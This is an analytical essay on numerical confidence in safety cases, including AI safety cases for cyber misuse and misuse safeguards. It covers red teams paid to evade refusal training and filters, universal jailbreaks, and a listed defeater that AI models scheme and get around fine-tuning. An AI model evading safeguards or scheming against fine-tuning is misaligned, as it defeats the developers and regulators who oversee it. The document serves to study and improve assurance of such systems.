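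### One weak claim among many strong ones

In six of the twelve methods, good evidence for some claims could hide missing or contrary evidence for others. In one of the six, a Dempster-Shafer method by Ayoub and colleagues, the assessor divides belief in each claim between "sufficient", "insufficient" and "uncertain". Graydon and Holloway expanded the method's example from two hazards to 21. Nineteen hazards have a sufficiency of 0.8 and one has 0.815. The remaining hazard has only 0.05, because the engineers typed the wrong premises into a theorem prover and their proof doesn't show what they intended. The method averages the 21 figures and gives the top-level claim 0.765, compared with 0.801 if that proof had been as good as the others.

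In another version, all the proofs are good, but operating records show that one hazard occurs far more often than the safety case allows. The top-level claim still gets 0.777. Ayoub and colleagues reject an argument when its uncertainty is very high relative to its sufficiency. Uncertainty is below 0.1 in both versions, so both arguments pass.

Bloomfield and Rushby discuss a simplified version with nineteen strong subclaims and one very weak one. If each strong subclaim has a confidence of 0.95 and the weak one has 0.05, the average is 0.905. They concede that their own formulas are not very sensitive to one weak subclaim among many. Their defence is that nobody would accept a claim with a confidence of 0.05 as true during the logical examination.

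A claim at 0.8 might well pass that examination, and if the other nineteen are at 0.99, the average is 0.98. Bloomfield and Rushby expect the calculation to expose subclaims that are true "but with less certainty than others", but an average of 0.98 does not reveal the claim at 0.8. The assessor could also accept twenty claims at 0.8 each, for an average of 0.8. If those claims are independent, the probability that all of them are true is only about 0.01.

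The logical examination also depends on someone noticing the problem. If nobody had noticed the wrong premises in the theorem prover, the assessor would have accepted the claim as true and given it the same 0.8 as the others. An outside reviewer must therefore check the yes-or-no judgements as well as the numbers, which requires access to the evidence for each claim.

Methods that multiply confidences can give a system with small doubts about many hazards the same rating as one with a serious doubt about a single hazard. Graydon and Holloway applied one such method, by Cyra and Górski, to a system with twenty hazards. The assessor is certain that the engineers have controlled four of them, has "very high" confidence about thirteen and "high" confidence about three. The resulting confidence that the system is safe is "very low". The result is the same for a second system, where the assessor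 is certain about nineteen hazards and has almost no evidence about the twentieth, so any threshold that rejects the second system would also reject the first.

Bloomfield and Rushby accept this criticism. Even if both systems deserve a low figure, the first needs slightly better evidence on sixteen hazards and the second needs work on one. A reader can't tell from the top-level figure which remedy a system needs.

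### Splitting one claim into ten

Engineers can list ten dangerous states of a system as separate hazards or as one hazard with ten variants, and this choice should not affect anyone's confidence that the system is safe. Graydon and Holloway found three methods of calculating confidence in which the choice changed the result.

Yamamoto's weighted average scores claims from −2 (strongly unsatisfied) to 2 (strongly satisfied). In one counterexample, nine of ten hazards score 2. The tenth scores −1 because the only evidence is the responsible engineer's opinion that the hazard probably isn't under control. The hazards average 1.7, and averaging this with another claim that scores 2 gives 1.85 for the whole system. If the engineers relabel the nine well-controlled hazards as one, the hazards average 0.5 and the system scores 1.25. The system's rating drops from "strongly satisfied" to "satisfied"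 without any change to the system or the evidence.

Graydon and Holloway report that, under Ayoub and colleagues' method, merging nineteen hazards into one cuts the top-level sufficiency from 0.765 to 0.079. The second figure appears to be a mistake, since the formula they quote gives 0.555 with equal weights. That is still a large drop, but uncertainty would be only about 0.07, so the merged argument would not fail for the reason they give.

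Bloomfield and Rushby restate the objection with two subclaims at 95% and 50%, which average 72.5%. Replacing the first with ten smaller subclaims, each also at 95%, raises the average to 90.9%. They call the example contrived, because an argument by separate parts should follow the natural divisions of its subject. They add that smaller subclaims would deserve less confidence. For instance, if engineers split one test campaign into ten, each small campaign gives weaker support than the whole.

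The comparison with a test campaign doesn't fit the hazard example. Splitting a campaign leaves less evidence in each part, whereas splitting a hazard replaces one broad claim with several narrower ones. "The engineers have controlled all ten states" implies "the engineers have controlled the first state", so anyone with 95% confidence in the broad claim must have at least 95% confidence in each narrow one.

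Bloomfield and Rushby have a better answer in their own weighted formula, where each part's weight is its share of the total concern. If the two original subclaims each have a weight of 0.5, the ten smaller ones should share the first 0.5, with 0.05 each:

10 × 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.725

If the ten subclaims split from the well-supported hazard share its original weight of one half, the result is the same as before the split. The result rises to 90.9% only if all eleven subclaims get equal weight, which raises that hazard's share to ten elevenths. Graydon and Holloway anticipated this answer and replied that the papers they examined weighted hazards equally and gave no other guidance. A reviewer should therefore ask how the developer chose the weights and whether they changed when someone revised the list of hazards.

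### A hazard list that hardly matters

Zhao, Zhang, Lu and Zeng published a Bayesian network in 2012 for the argument that a system is safe because its engineers have eliminated hazards A and B. (A different Zhao proposed machine-readable test records.) The argument depends on the list of hazards being complete, so one node represents confidence that it is. Graydon and Holloway changed that confidence from the original 85% to 99.9% and then to 0.1%, keeping everything else the same. Confidence in safety barely changed, as the middle column shows.

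| Confidence that the list is complete | Confidence in safety, Zhao and colleagues' network | Confidence in safety, Bloomfield and Rushby's method |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 89.996% | 89.9% |
| 85% | 89.460% | 76.5% |
| 0.1% | 86.404% | 0.09% |

The cause is a single probability table. In the network, an incomplete list lowers confidence in safety only if information about the missing hazards is obtainable, and even then the premises remain adequate with probability 0.8. Since confidence that A and B are gone is 90%, confidence in safety can't fall below 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, however bad the list is. Zhao and colleagues called this table "very arbitrary" and wanted experts to discuss it in practice. The printed inputs also don't reproduce the results, because they include an 85% chance that the information is obtainable, while all three results require 20%. With 85%, the lowest result would be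 about 75%, which is still far too high for someone who has no confidence in the list.

Bloomfield and Rushby treat completeness as a sideclaim and multiply confidence in it by the 90%, which gives the right-hand column. They misquote the lowest input as 0.01% and therefore print 0.009% instead of 0.09%. They point out that the logical examination would reject an argument with such a doubtful sideclaim before anyone multiplied the confidences.

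Their values change with the hazard list as they should. But the 0.09%, like any such product, leaves out systems that are safe even though the list is incomplete, so reading it as a 99.91% chance of danger would be as large a mistake as the one in the network.

Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that one fixed network pattern cannot suit every argument. Another of Graydon and Holloway's examples supports this. A pattern from the European project SERENE calculates safety from separate nodes for the frequency and severity of failures. Graydon and Holloway invented two systems that have the same four frequencies and the same four severities, but paired differently. The expected harm is about 1 unit in the system whose worst failure is among the rarest, and a million units in the system whose worst failure is the most common. The network gives identical results for both because it does not represent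 which severity goes with which frequency.

### Passing the tests and being accurate

In a March 2026 revision, Bloomfield and Rushby again claim that their method is not susceptible to these counterexamples. Barrett and colleagues chose Assurance 2.0 for their study of AI safety cases partly because of the claim that it avoids the problems Graydon and Holloway had found.

The claim is fair for the three cases above if assessors apply the logical examination strictly and choose weights by risk. But a method can avoid every known counterexample and still produce wrong numbers. Graydon and Holloway put the burden of proof on whoever proposes a method, and found only two attempts to meet that burden with data.

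Cyra and Górski asked 31 master's students to judge simple arguments, then compared the judgements with their formulas' results. The two typically differed by between 0.66 and 1.10 steps on the rating scale. When the students judged the same argument twice, their two answers differed by about as much. However, Cyra and Górski had used the same judgements to tune the formulas, and agreement with students does not show that the students were right. Nair and colleagues presented their method to 21 safety experts. Thirteen agreed that it would make assessments more accurate and eight were neutral, but none of them had data on its accuracy.

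Graydon and Holloway suggest three tests for future methods. First, different people who apply the method to the same argument should get similar results, though a method could pass this test by always reporting "medium confidence". Second, different but acceptable arguments for the same system should get similar results. Third, systems with high calculated confidence should have fewer accidents. The third test is the most important. It is also the hardest to carry out, because accidents are rare and most safety cases are confidential.

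They also note that few of the papers explain what a decision-maker should do with the result. If a method yields 80% and the paper doesn't specify whether that is enough to put a system into service, nobody can check whether the method leads to good decisions.

### The chance that the whole argument is wrong

A safety case may claim a very low risk and still contain an error that nobody has noticed. Bloomfield and Rushby include this possibility with a formula of the same form as Bloomfield's for equipment that must work on demand:

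R = P(ok) × R(ok) + (1 − P(ok)) × R(not ok)

P(ok) is the probability that the argument is correct, R(ok) is the risk if it is correct, and R(not ok) is the risk if it is wrong. If the claimed risk is one in a million, trust in the argument is 99%, and the risk if the argument is wrong is 1%, the total risk is 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.01, or about one in ten thousand. This is about a hundred times the claimed risk, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is wrong.

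| Claimed risk | Trust in the argument | Risk if it fails | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 99% | 1% | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 99% | 1% | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in a million | 99.9% | 1% | about 1 in 90,000 |
| 1 in a million | 99% | 0.1% | about 1 in 90,000 |

A developer who refines the analysis until the claimed risk is a thousand times lower barely reduces the total risk. Better checking of the argument, or a safeguard that still works if the argument is wrong, reduces the total risk to about a ninth.

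*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) makes the same point about catastrophic risks. When a report puts the probability of a disaster at one in a billion, that is the probability given that the report's argument is sound. No argument can fully account for the chance that it is wrong, because that would take a further argument about the first one. Allowing for this chance matters most when the claimed risk is tiny. If an argument puts the risk at 10%, a small chance of error hardly changes the figure.

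To estimate how often careful arguments fail, Ord and colleagues looked at errors in science and medicine. One study estimated that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones. Hospital staff, who have every reason to be careful, give the wrong dose in about 1–2% of drug administrations. These figures are a rough guide to the error rate in safety cases, but they make it hard to justify 99.9999% confidence in any long argument.

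Mistakes can also enter before the calculation begins. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old failed because the physics itself was incomplete, as nobody at the time knew that radioactive decay heats the planet.

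Ord and colleagues' main case is the safety of particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in the United States, physicists put the risk that it would create a form of matter that could consume the Earth below two in a billion per year. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one in ten thousand chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the claimed risk.

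The safety argument turned out to have a flaw. It relied on the fact that natural collisions in space had not destroyed the Earth or the Moon. In 2005, after the collider had run for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that people can only observe a planet that has survived, so its survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Their corrected estimate of the risk was below one in a trillion per year. The flaw did not indicate danger, which is why R(not ok) has to be a separate number from the chance of a flaw.

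The weakest part of the calculation is the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues admit that there is "very little idea" of what this number should be for the Large Hadron Collider, so they work backwards. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, and the chance of a flaw in the safety argument is one in ten thousand, the chance of destroying the Earth given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. Anyone who wants to proceed then has to argue that it is that low. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies this reasoning to courts, and treats the chance of a flawed assessment as making up most of the upper limit on the collider's risk. The formula gives this result if R(not ok), the risk when the assessment is flawed, is set to its maximum of 1.

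Ord and colleagues argue that when the claimed risk is one in a billion, nearly any error that matters raises the estimate. They agree that an unnoticed error can in general also mean the true risk is lower, but an estimate that small has almost no room to fall. They also think the chance of error can be reduced. A second argument that does not depend on the first makes it less likely that both fail, and having other people repeat the calculations removes many mistakes. They recommend that one team try to assess the risk objectively while another tries to show that the danger is real, with each criticising the other's work. This suggests that an independent argument for the same conclusion may be more useful to an outside reviewer than a more precise estimate from the developer.

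### Does a number mislead?

Graydon and Holloway's last objection would apply even to a method with no known counterexamples. Readers tend to trust a figure such as 89.9% more than a phrase such as "fairly confident", even when equally little is known about the accuracy of either. Graydon and Holloway call this the fallacy of overprecision, and think it can make a calculation riskier than a verbal assessment when the quality of both is unknown. They quote the reliability researcher Bev Littlewood's warning about "superficially plausible nonsense".

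In Bloomfield and Rushby's historical examples, vague words misled officials before the Bay of Pigs invasion, and risk figures misled managers before the loss of *Challenger*. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) instead uses *Challenger* to argue that anyone choosing between launching and waiting must work with rough, disputed probabilities taken from experts' judgements. The engineers had no large statistical trials behind their warning either. Refusing to estimate does not avoid the choice, because doing nothing is also an option with risks.

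These examples do not show whether verbal or numerical estimates are misleading more often. We don't know whether percentages would have changed the Bay of Pigs decision, and the planners' figures could also have been badly wrong.

Barrett and colleagues report that Bloomfield and Rushby attached little significance to the absolute values from their earlier formulas and recommended them only for comparisons. This reasonable precaution conflicts with using a calculated confidence as P(ok), because the formula for total risk needs an absolute value. Using a range can partly resolve the conflict. If trust in the argument is between 90% and 99.9%, and the other inputs stay at one in a million and 1%, the total risk is between about one in a thousand and one in 90,000. That range is too wide to rank two similar systems, but it is enough to reject a claim that the risk is one in a million.

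## Trials of numerical confidence on frontier AI safety cases

In February 2025, Barrett and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to part of a safety case template for frontier AI, which researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute had published in 2024. They used the formulas that Bloomfield and Rushby then recommended, the sum of doubts and the product. The template is an inability argument about cyber misuse, and its top-level claim is that deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk. This requires that the system give no extra help with conventional attacks and pose no risk of novel ones. A developer can test the first requirement, but nobody can write test tasks for a type of attack that doesn't exist yet, so the template relies on monitoring after release to deal with novel attacks.

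Barrett and colleagues expanded the part about novel attacks into the hypothetical argument mentioned earlier, that the developer would detect a new type of AI-assisted attack and take the system offline within seven days.

### Seven components at 99.3%

The expanded argument needs seven confidence figures, all of which Barrett and colleagues made up for illustration.

| Claim | Confidence given the evidence | Confidence in the sideclaim | Product |
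|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects every novel attack within 1 day | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| The developer revises the safety case within 5 days of detection | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| The system goes offline within 1 day of the top-level claim becoming false | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |
| The three activities follow one another without delay | | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The sideclaims in the first three rows are about the evidence. For example, the evidence for the third claim is a successful shutdown drill, and its sideclaim is that the drill was representative of a real emergency.

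Multiplying all seven figures gives a confidence of 0.17 in the seven-day limit. The seven doubts add up to 1.5, so the sum of doubts guarantees nothing and the result is 0. Barrett and colleagues then asked how high the seven figures would have to be for an overall confidence of 95%, if all seven were equal:

- Sum of doubts: 7c − 6 = 0.95, so c = 0.9929
- Product: c⁷ = 0.95, so c = 0.9927

Both formulas require about 99.3% confidence in each component. A well-calibrated person with that much confidence in each of a set of claims will be wrong on roughly one in 140. A complete safety case would have many more components. With seventy, the sum of doubts would require 99.93% confidence in each, or roughly one error in 1,400 claims.

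This arithmetic applies to any seven claims that are all needed, whether they concern an AI system or a bridge. For AI, Barrett and colleagues conjecture that such high figures would be very hard to reach for claims about new technology and future attackers, though they leave open whether someone might find a practical way to do it. The difficulty is plain in this fragment, where one claim is a forecast of what executives would do under commercial pressure.

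The 99.3% requirement also depends on what the assessor knows about how the components' doubts are related. The sum of doubts doesn't require independence, although Barrett and colleagues list it as an assumption of both formulas. If each of the seven components has a confidence of 95%, the sum of doubts guarantees overall confidence of at least 65%, and the product gives about 70%. If a single shared weakness accounts for all seven doubts, overall confidence is 95%. An assessor who could show that the doubts overlap would therefore need less than 99.3% for each component. Barrett and colleagues point out that the three activities in the example may well share a budget and staff, but they did not model this.

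Like Bloomfield and Rushby, Barrett and colleagues would use the results only for comparisons. They suggest that a detailed shared understanding of the risks between developers and regulators may be a more realistic aim than a trusted absolute figure.

### Taking the system offline within a week

Ten months later, Bloomfield and Rushby reworked the example with the three products from the table, 48% for detection, 81% for revision and 56% for removal. The doubts add up to 1.15, so the sum-of-doubts method again gives 0. Multiplying the three figures gives 21.8%. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that this product is exact here, because each figure assumes that the step before it has succeeded. The 81%, for instance, is the probability that the developer revises the safety case within five days *of detection*, so it is conditional, as the chain rule requires.

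Their 21.8% leaves out the sideclaim that there are no delays between the activities. Including it at 0.8 brings the result back to 17%.

The claims as worded also don't quite establish that the product is exact. The chain rule requires the probability of a timely revision given that detection took *no more than a day*, but the claim about revision covers attacks detected at any time. These probabilities could differ because an understaffed team may be slow at both detection and revision. Suppose the developer revises the safety case in time with probability 0.95 after prompt detection and 0.68 after late detection. The overall probability of a timely revision is still 0.81, but the chance that all three activities meet their limits rises from 21.8% to about 26%.

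Even a correct value for that chance would not be the probability of meeting the seven-day limit, because the product leaves out cases where a step exceeds its own limit but the developer still finishes on time. For example, revision could exceed its limit by taking six days, and the developer would still finish within seven if detection and removal took half a day each.

These corrections may not affect a decision. The probability that all three activities meet their limits is at most 0.48, the lowest of their individual probabilities, regardless of how the activities depend on each other. A board that wanted 95% confidence from this argument could reject it without knowing whether 17%, 22% or 26% is correct.

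Barrett and colleagues used the example to decide which objection the developer should investigate first. One defeater is that past novel attacks went undetected for many weeks. If the developer refuted it and confidence in detection given the evidence rose from 0.6 to 0.85, the overall result would rise from 0.17 to 0.25. The other is that executives under pressure might ignore the shutdown procedure. Refuting that would raise the result only to 0.20. They combine these gains with two further estimates:

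priority = (probability that the defeater is correct + gain from refuting it) / effort to investigate it

Undetected attacks score 1.38 and pressure on executives scores 0.85. The gains of 0.08 and 0.03 hardly affect these scores, because the formula adds them to much larger probabilities, 0.75 and 0.65. A defeater could therefore rank first even if refuting it would gain nothing. Barrett and colleagues note the difference in scale and recommend testing other weights.

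The objection about undetected attacks also leads to a problem that no choice of weights can solve. The developer relies on monitoring because nobody can foresee novel attacks, but accepting any remaining doubt about the monitoring requires estimating the harm from those same attacks. Another part of the hypothetical argument bases this estimate on past attacks. It argues that because no novel attack has caused more than $1 billion of damage in the seven days after its detection, an AI-assisted one won't either. This figure leaves out damage before detection, which could be most of the total if an attack goes unnoticed for weeks.

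### Asking a language model for the probabilities

In a Delphi study, experts give estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own over several rounds. Barrett and colleagues had no panel of experts, so they used 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model. They gave them 40 different roles, such as macroeconomist, technology futurist and regulatory policy analyst.

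Each instance received a description of a possible event and estimated its probability. A program calculated the average and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the answers differed. If the standard deviation was below 10 percentage points, the process stopped. Otherwise, each instance received the individual answers and a summary of them, then estimated again, for up to five rounds. The final figure is an average that gives more weight to instances whose answers changed little between rounds.

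Barrett and colleagues tested the procedure on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. All had appeared after the language model's training data ended, and their answers were known by the time of the test. The procedure was better calibrated on these questions than the website's human forecasters, even though the humans could use more recent news. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.

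A forecaster can be well calibrated while knowing little about individual questions. If 40 of the 100 events happened, someone who answered "40%" every time would be perfectly calibrated. The language model's answers were less extreme than the human forecasts, and Barrett and colleagues say this is why its calibration score was better.

They then applied the procedure to eight defeaters from the cyber misuse template, running it ten times for each.

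| Defeater | Average probability | Standard deviation over ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers' own data sets undermine the evaluation | 73% | 4 points |
| Cyber risks may outpace monitoring | 71% | 6 points |
| Serious attacks may stay undisclosed | 69% | 5 points |
| Combined scores miss real capabilities | 68% | 5 points |
| Developers have incentives against shutdowns | 67% | 6 points |
| Evaluators may bias tasks under pressure | 66% | 4 points |
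| The developer has little view of later enhancements to the model | 62% | 7 points |
| AI models scheme and get around fine-tuning | 19% | 5 points |

Barrett and colleagues published the script, so an outsider with access to the same language model can repeat the estimates. A reviewer could also add or remove evidence in the description and see whether the probability changes. Nobody can do this with a figure from a private conversation among the developer's staff. If the developer and reviewer agreed on the wording and settings beforehand, the developer could not keep asking until it got a convenient answer.

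But the small variation between runs shows only that the procedure gives consistent answers. The 50 instances share the same training, so an error in that training can affect all of them, whatever their roles. Showing them each other's answers encourages agreement, and an instance that keeps repeating the same number gets more weight even if the number is wrong. Seven of the eight averages lie within 11 points of each other, so a single run could easily rank them differently.

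The Metaculus test is weak evidence that these figures are accurate, because its questions had definite answers that people could look up later. It's unclear what observation would settle whether "cyber risks *may* outpace monitoring", so nobody can check whether 71% was a good estimate. A newer language model might forecast better, but nobody could check its estimate for this claim either. Barrett and colleagues expect developers to use human experts for now, possibly assisted by language models.

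### A risk calculation that outsiders can repeat

All the numbers in Barrett and colleagues' fragment are confidences, whereas *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) calculates a risk. Its top-level claim is that this risk stays below a threshold. The hypothetical developer in the paper has an AI assistant that could help novices cause large-scale harm, so the developer cannot make an inability argument. It relies on safeguards such as refusal training, filters on requests and answers, and bans for suspicious users.

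The calculation has three sources of input:

- Experts estimate how many novices attempt the harm each year, how long they persist, how much damage a success would cause, and how the chance of success grows with time if no assistant is available.
- Tests of the assistant without safeguards show how much faster the chance of success grows with its help, and how many requests a novice makes per day.
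- A red team, people paid to get around the safeguards, shows how long this takes for a given number of requests.

Each risk has the same form:

risk = attempts per year × damage per success × average chance of success

The added risk is the risk with the safeguarded assistant minus the risk with no assistant. Safeguards affect the calculation only through the time it takes to evade them. If a novice would have a 1% chance of success after 30 days with an unprotected assistant, and evading the safeguards takes another 60 days, the novice reaches a 1% chance after 90 days.

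In the following invented example, there are 20 attempts a year and a success causes $500 million of damage. Half of the novices give up after 30 days and half after 90.

| Situation | Success after 30 days | Success after 90 days | Average | Risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.3% | $30 million |
| Assistant without safeguards | 1% | 3% | 2% | $200 million |
| Two days of evasion per working day | 0.2% | 1% | 0.6% | $60 million |
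| One day of evasion per working day | 0.4% | 1.5% | 0.95% | $95 million |

If the threshold for added risk is $50 million a year, the assistant passes when evasion takes two days per working day, because it adds $30 million, and fails when evasion takes one day, because it adds $65 million. A reviewer could conclude that the result depends on the red team's skill. Clymer and colleagues would have the developer hire people with a record of evading safeguards, pay them large sums for success and give them at least as much information as a real novice would have. When the system would have banned them, it would instead notify them and add the time needed to get a new account to their score, so that they can continue the search.

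Clymer and colleagues published the equations, the assumptions and an interactive version that anyone can run with other inputs, but no results from a real developer. They call the calculation a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". An outsider can repeat the calculation, but it does not show whether any existing AI assistant is safe.

They list six assumptions and say that some are false but all can be made conservative. One is that novices make the same requests as they would without safeguards but take longer. This can understate the risk. If a novice spent eight days evading safeguards for each day of work, 90 days would yield only ten days' worth of help and a 0.2% chance of success. A novice with no assistant has a 0.5% chance, so by these equations the assistant would reduce the risk. In practice, the novice would stop using it. A reviewer could correct this by using the higher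 of the two chances.

Another assumption is that attempts are independent, which fails if someone publishes a universal jailbreak, a method that gets any request past the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues simulate this case separately. With their example inputs, the risk crosses the threshold three months after such a jailbreak appears, and the developer has promised to respond within one month. The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak does not attract more attempts. If it did, the risk would rise faster, leaving the developer less time to respond.

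The written argument around the calculation has a gap that a reviewer could find without any data. In the full version of the safety case, the first claim is that the assistant can push a class of risk above the $50 million threshold only by increasing the risk from one pathway. The next claim is that this pathway stays below the threshold. But if the pathway adds $30 million and other pathways together add $25 million, both claims are true and the total is still above the threshold. In the summary, the first claim is instead that the assistant poses no risk through other pathways, which closes the gap.

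Clymer and colleagues give no confidence figures for their claims, many of which have only "expert assessment" as evidence. A reviewer can add such figures using the formula for the chance that an argument is wrong. The calculated added risk is $30 million. Suppose that if the argument is wrong, the safeguards achieve nothing and the assistant adds $170 million of risk instead. At 90% confidence in the argument, the expected added risk is 0.9 × $30 million + 0.1 × $170 million, or $44 million. At 80% confidence it is $58 million, which is above the threshold. The calculated risk is therefore acceptable only to someone more than about 86% confident in the rest of the safety case.

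### Departures from established safety engineering

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that frontier AI safety cases take their name from industries such as aviation and nuclear power but leave out much of the method. Researchers who proposed safety cases for AI cited their use in those industries. Feakins and colleagues, who work at the University of York, where GSN originated, reply that this precedent supports using safety cases for AI only if they follow the same methods.

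They mainly object that AI developers examine a finished system and argue that it is safe because tests found nothing dangerous. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and tests are only one step in that process. A similar safety case for an AI model would begin before training, with decisions such as which dangerous material to leave out of the training data, and continue until the developer withdraws the model.

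Clymer and colleagues' example partly meets this demand. The developer keeps testing the safeguards after release and commits to correcting them or restricting access. But the example starts from an assistant that is already dangerous without safeguards, and does not cover whether different training could have avoided this. The calculation could include the choice of training, since a less capable assistant would lower the chances of success in the second row of the table.

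Feakins and colleagues also criticise the cyber misuse template for placing evidence directly under the claim that the AI system poses no risk of novel attacks, with no argument to connect them. Barrett and colleagues expanded this same claim. Originally, an assessor could give it a single figure, perhaps 0.9, without considering delays between activities or pressure on executives. The expanded argument makes those doubts explicit, and its calculated confidence in the seven-day limit alone is 0.17. A regulator who simply demanded a high number would therefore discourage the fuller arguments that safety engineers recommend.

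Following established practice would not by itself prove that an AI system is safe, because there is little evidence that safety cases work even in older industries. Engineers can often explain how a design decision prevents a particular failure, but this is much harder for a large neural network, so AI developers may have to rely more on tests. The criticism is strongest for claims that no test of an AI model could support. Feakins and colleagues object to a suggestion that arguments about a developer's organisation and training culture matter only for less capable AI systems, since more capable ones may need a safer organisation around them. In the seven-day example, confidence in the shutdown depends on who can order it, whether that person answers to the people who would lose revenue, and what happened the last time someone tried.

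## Studies of the people and programs that review safety arguments

In *Formalism in Safety Cases*, Rushby (2010) proposes a thought experiment in which someone slightly damages a sound safety case so that the argument no longer works, then gives it to a human reviewer. He asks how confident we can be that the reviewer will notice. He had reason to ask because real safety cases are very large, and an experienced practitioner had told him that where safety culture is weak, reviewers might accept almost any safety case after probing a few minor details to show diligence.

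In the cyberattack example, a researcher could plant a flaw by deleting C, the claim that the test results carry over to deployment. The researcher could then give some reviewers the developer's paragraph, others the diagram and others the model with its probabilities, and measure how many planted flaws each group finds, how many sound steps it wrongly rejects and how long it takes.

The choice of flaws would affect the result. A calculation exposes the problem if the developer raises its confidence in T to 0.95 without new evidence. But if the developer deletes C, the calculated confidence in T rises, and the higher number might reassure a reviewer who would have noticed the omission in a prose argument.

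### Flaws in three real safety cases

Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, looked for flaws already present in three published safety cases. Two of the researchers separately read parts of each case, marked all the reasoning they thought faulty, and then met to agree on which marks were justified. Two of the cases were preliminary and concerned European air traffic, and the third concerned a proposed store for radioactive waste in a Swiss clay formation.

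| Safety case | Part reviewed | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Found by both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less vertical distance between aircraft | 9 pages of GSN | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Radioactive waste store | 22 pages of prose | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Unified air traffic management | 2 pages of GSN | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |

Only 8 of the 45 flaws were on both reviewers' lists. Part of the difference arose because the first case repeats one faulty type of inference many times, and reviewer A stopped marking it after the first few. But even without that category, only 4 of the remaining 29 flaws were on both lists. In the first case, each reviewer marked two passages as ambiguous, and they chose different passages.

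The overlap can also be used to estimate how many flaws both reviewers missed. Outside the repeated category, B found 4 of the 22 flaws that A found, or about 18%. If B had the same chance of noticing every flaw, the 11 flaws B found would be about 18% of the total. That would make the total about 60, about half of which neither reviewer found. This estimate is crude because some flaws are easier to notice than others and the reviewers did not always agree on what counted as a flaw.

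Some of the mistakes were basic. In the first case, four premises support the claim that there is enough evidence that the design of the flight crews' training is valid, but three of them state only that someone has specified some part of the training. In the case for unified management, the argument is that the airspace is safe because each region is safe. Both reviewers noticed that this leaves out what happens when a controller hands an aircraft over to the next region.

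A formal model would not automatically have prevented either mistake, because software that receives a faulty step as a rule will accept it.

The two reviewers were not experts in air traffic or nuclear waste, and Greenwell and colleagues chose cases that non-experts could follow. They wanted to collect examples of bad reasoning, not to measure reviewers. They used these examples and textbooks to compile a list of 33 fallacies for reviewers to look for. The list includes "pseudo-precision" and "faith in probability", so adding numbers to an argument can introduce flaws as well as expose them. In *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues suggest using software to help find fallacies, because human review is slow and requires expensive expertise.

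According to *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2019), companies that adopt GSN find that it helps people understand the safety argument. This finding comes from users' experience rather than measurement, and people who understand an argument better may still miss its flaws. Greenwell and colleagues found far more flaws in 11 pages of diagrams than in 22 pages of prose. The diagrams may have made flaws easier to see, or the waste case, which was written in prose, may have been better, as both reviewers thought. An experiment would have to present the same argument in both forms to tell these explanations apart.

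### Why practitioners avoid the numbers

Most empirical research on safety cases relies on practitioners' accounts, partly because companies keep real cases confidential. For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 people who had worked on real assurance cases, which include safety cases and similar arguments about security or reliability. The participants averaged 16 years of experience in assurance, and 16 of the 19 had reviewed cases. They were recruited from the researchers' own professional networks, so the group may not be typical.

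All 19 participants used peer or independent review to gain confidence in a case, though one thought that people already trusted peer review too much. Twelve had used defeaters and nine had used checklists. Only five described checking, step by step, whether the argument's premises support its conclusion. This check is the most likely to catch mistakes like those in the air traffic cases, but it takes a lot of work in a large case.

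Another participant's organisation had been writing a safety case for every product release before it started looking for defeaters. It then found about 25 problems that nobody had noticed, roughly half of them hard to fix. This is one person's recollection, but it suggests that ordinary review had missed a lot.

Only two participants had used a numerical method on a real system. The table compares experience with opinion.

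| Experience with numerical methods | Negative | Positive | No clear opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had not heard of them | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Knew of them, but had not used them on a real system | 11 | 0 | 2 |
| Had used them on a real system | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Unclear | 1 | 0 | 0 |

At least 12 of the 13 critics had therefore never used such a method on a real system, and one first heard of the idea during the interview. They may still be right. Some had tried the methods on small examples, and an experienced engineer can have good reasons not to try an unproven method on a real project.

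The critics mainly worried that nobody knows whether the results are accurate. Some argued that "a number with no basis in reality is worse than no number", because managers who rightly trust calculations elsewhere in engineering may trust this one too. Others doubted that people who understand the evidence well can express that understanding as a probability. One participant imagined telling a regulator that the company was 86% confident the system would not harm anyone, and then having to prove that figure.

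Ten participants considered the results' difficulty of interpretation a barrier because, as Graydon and Holloway had argued, it is unclear what figure would be enough to put a system into service. Nine mentioned subjectivity, since two assessors may choose quite different figures. Greenwell and colleagues' results show that reviewers who use no numbers also disagree. Numbers at least let reviewers see which claims they disagree about.

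The one supporter had found that experts give more useful judgements when they react to an initial figure, even an arbitrary one. That figure may also pull their answers towards it, so a reviewer would want to know who chose it.

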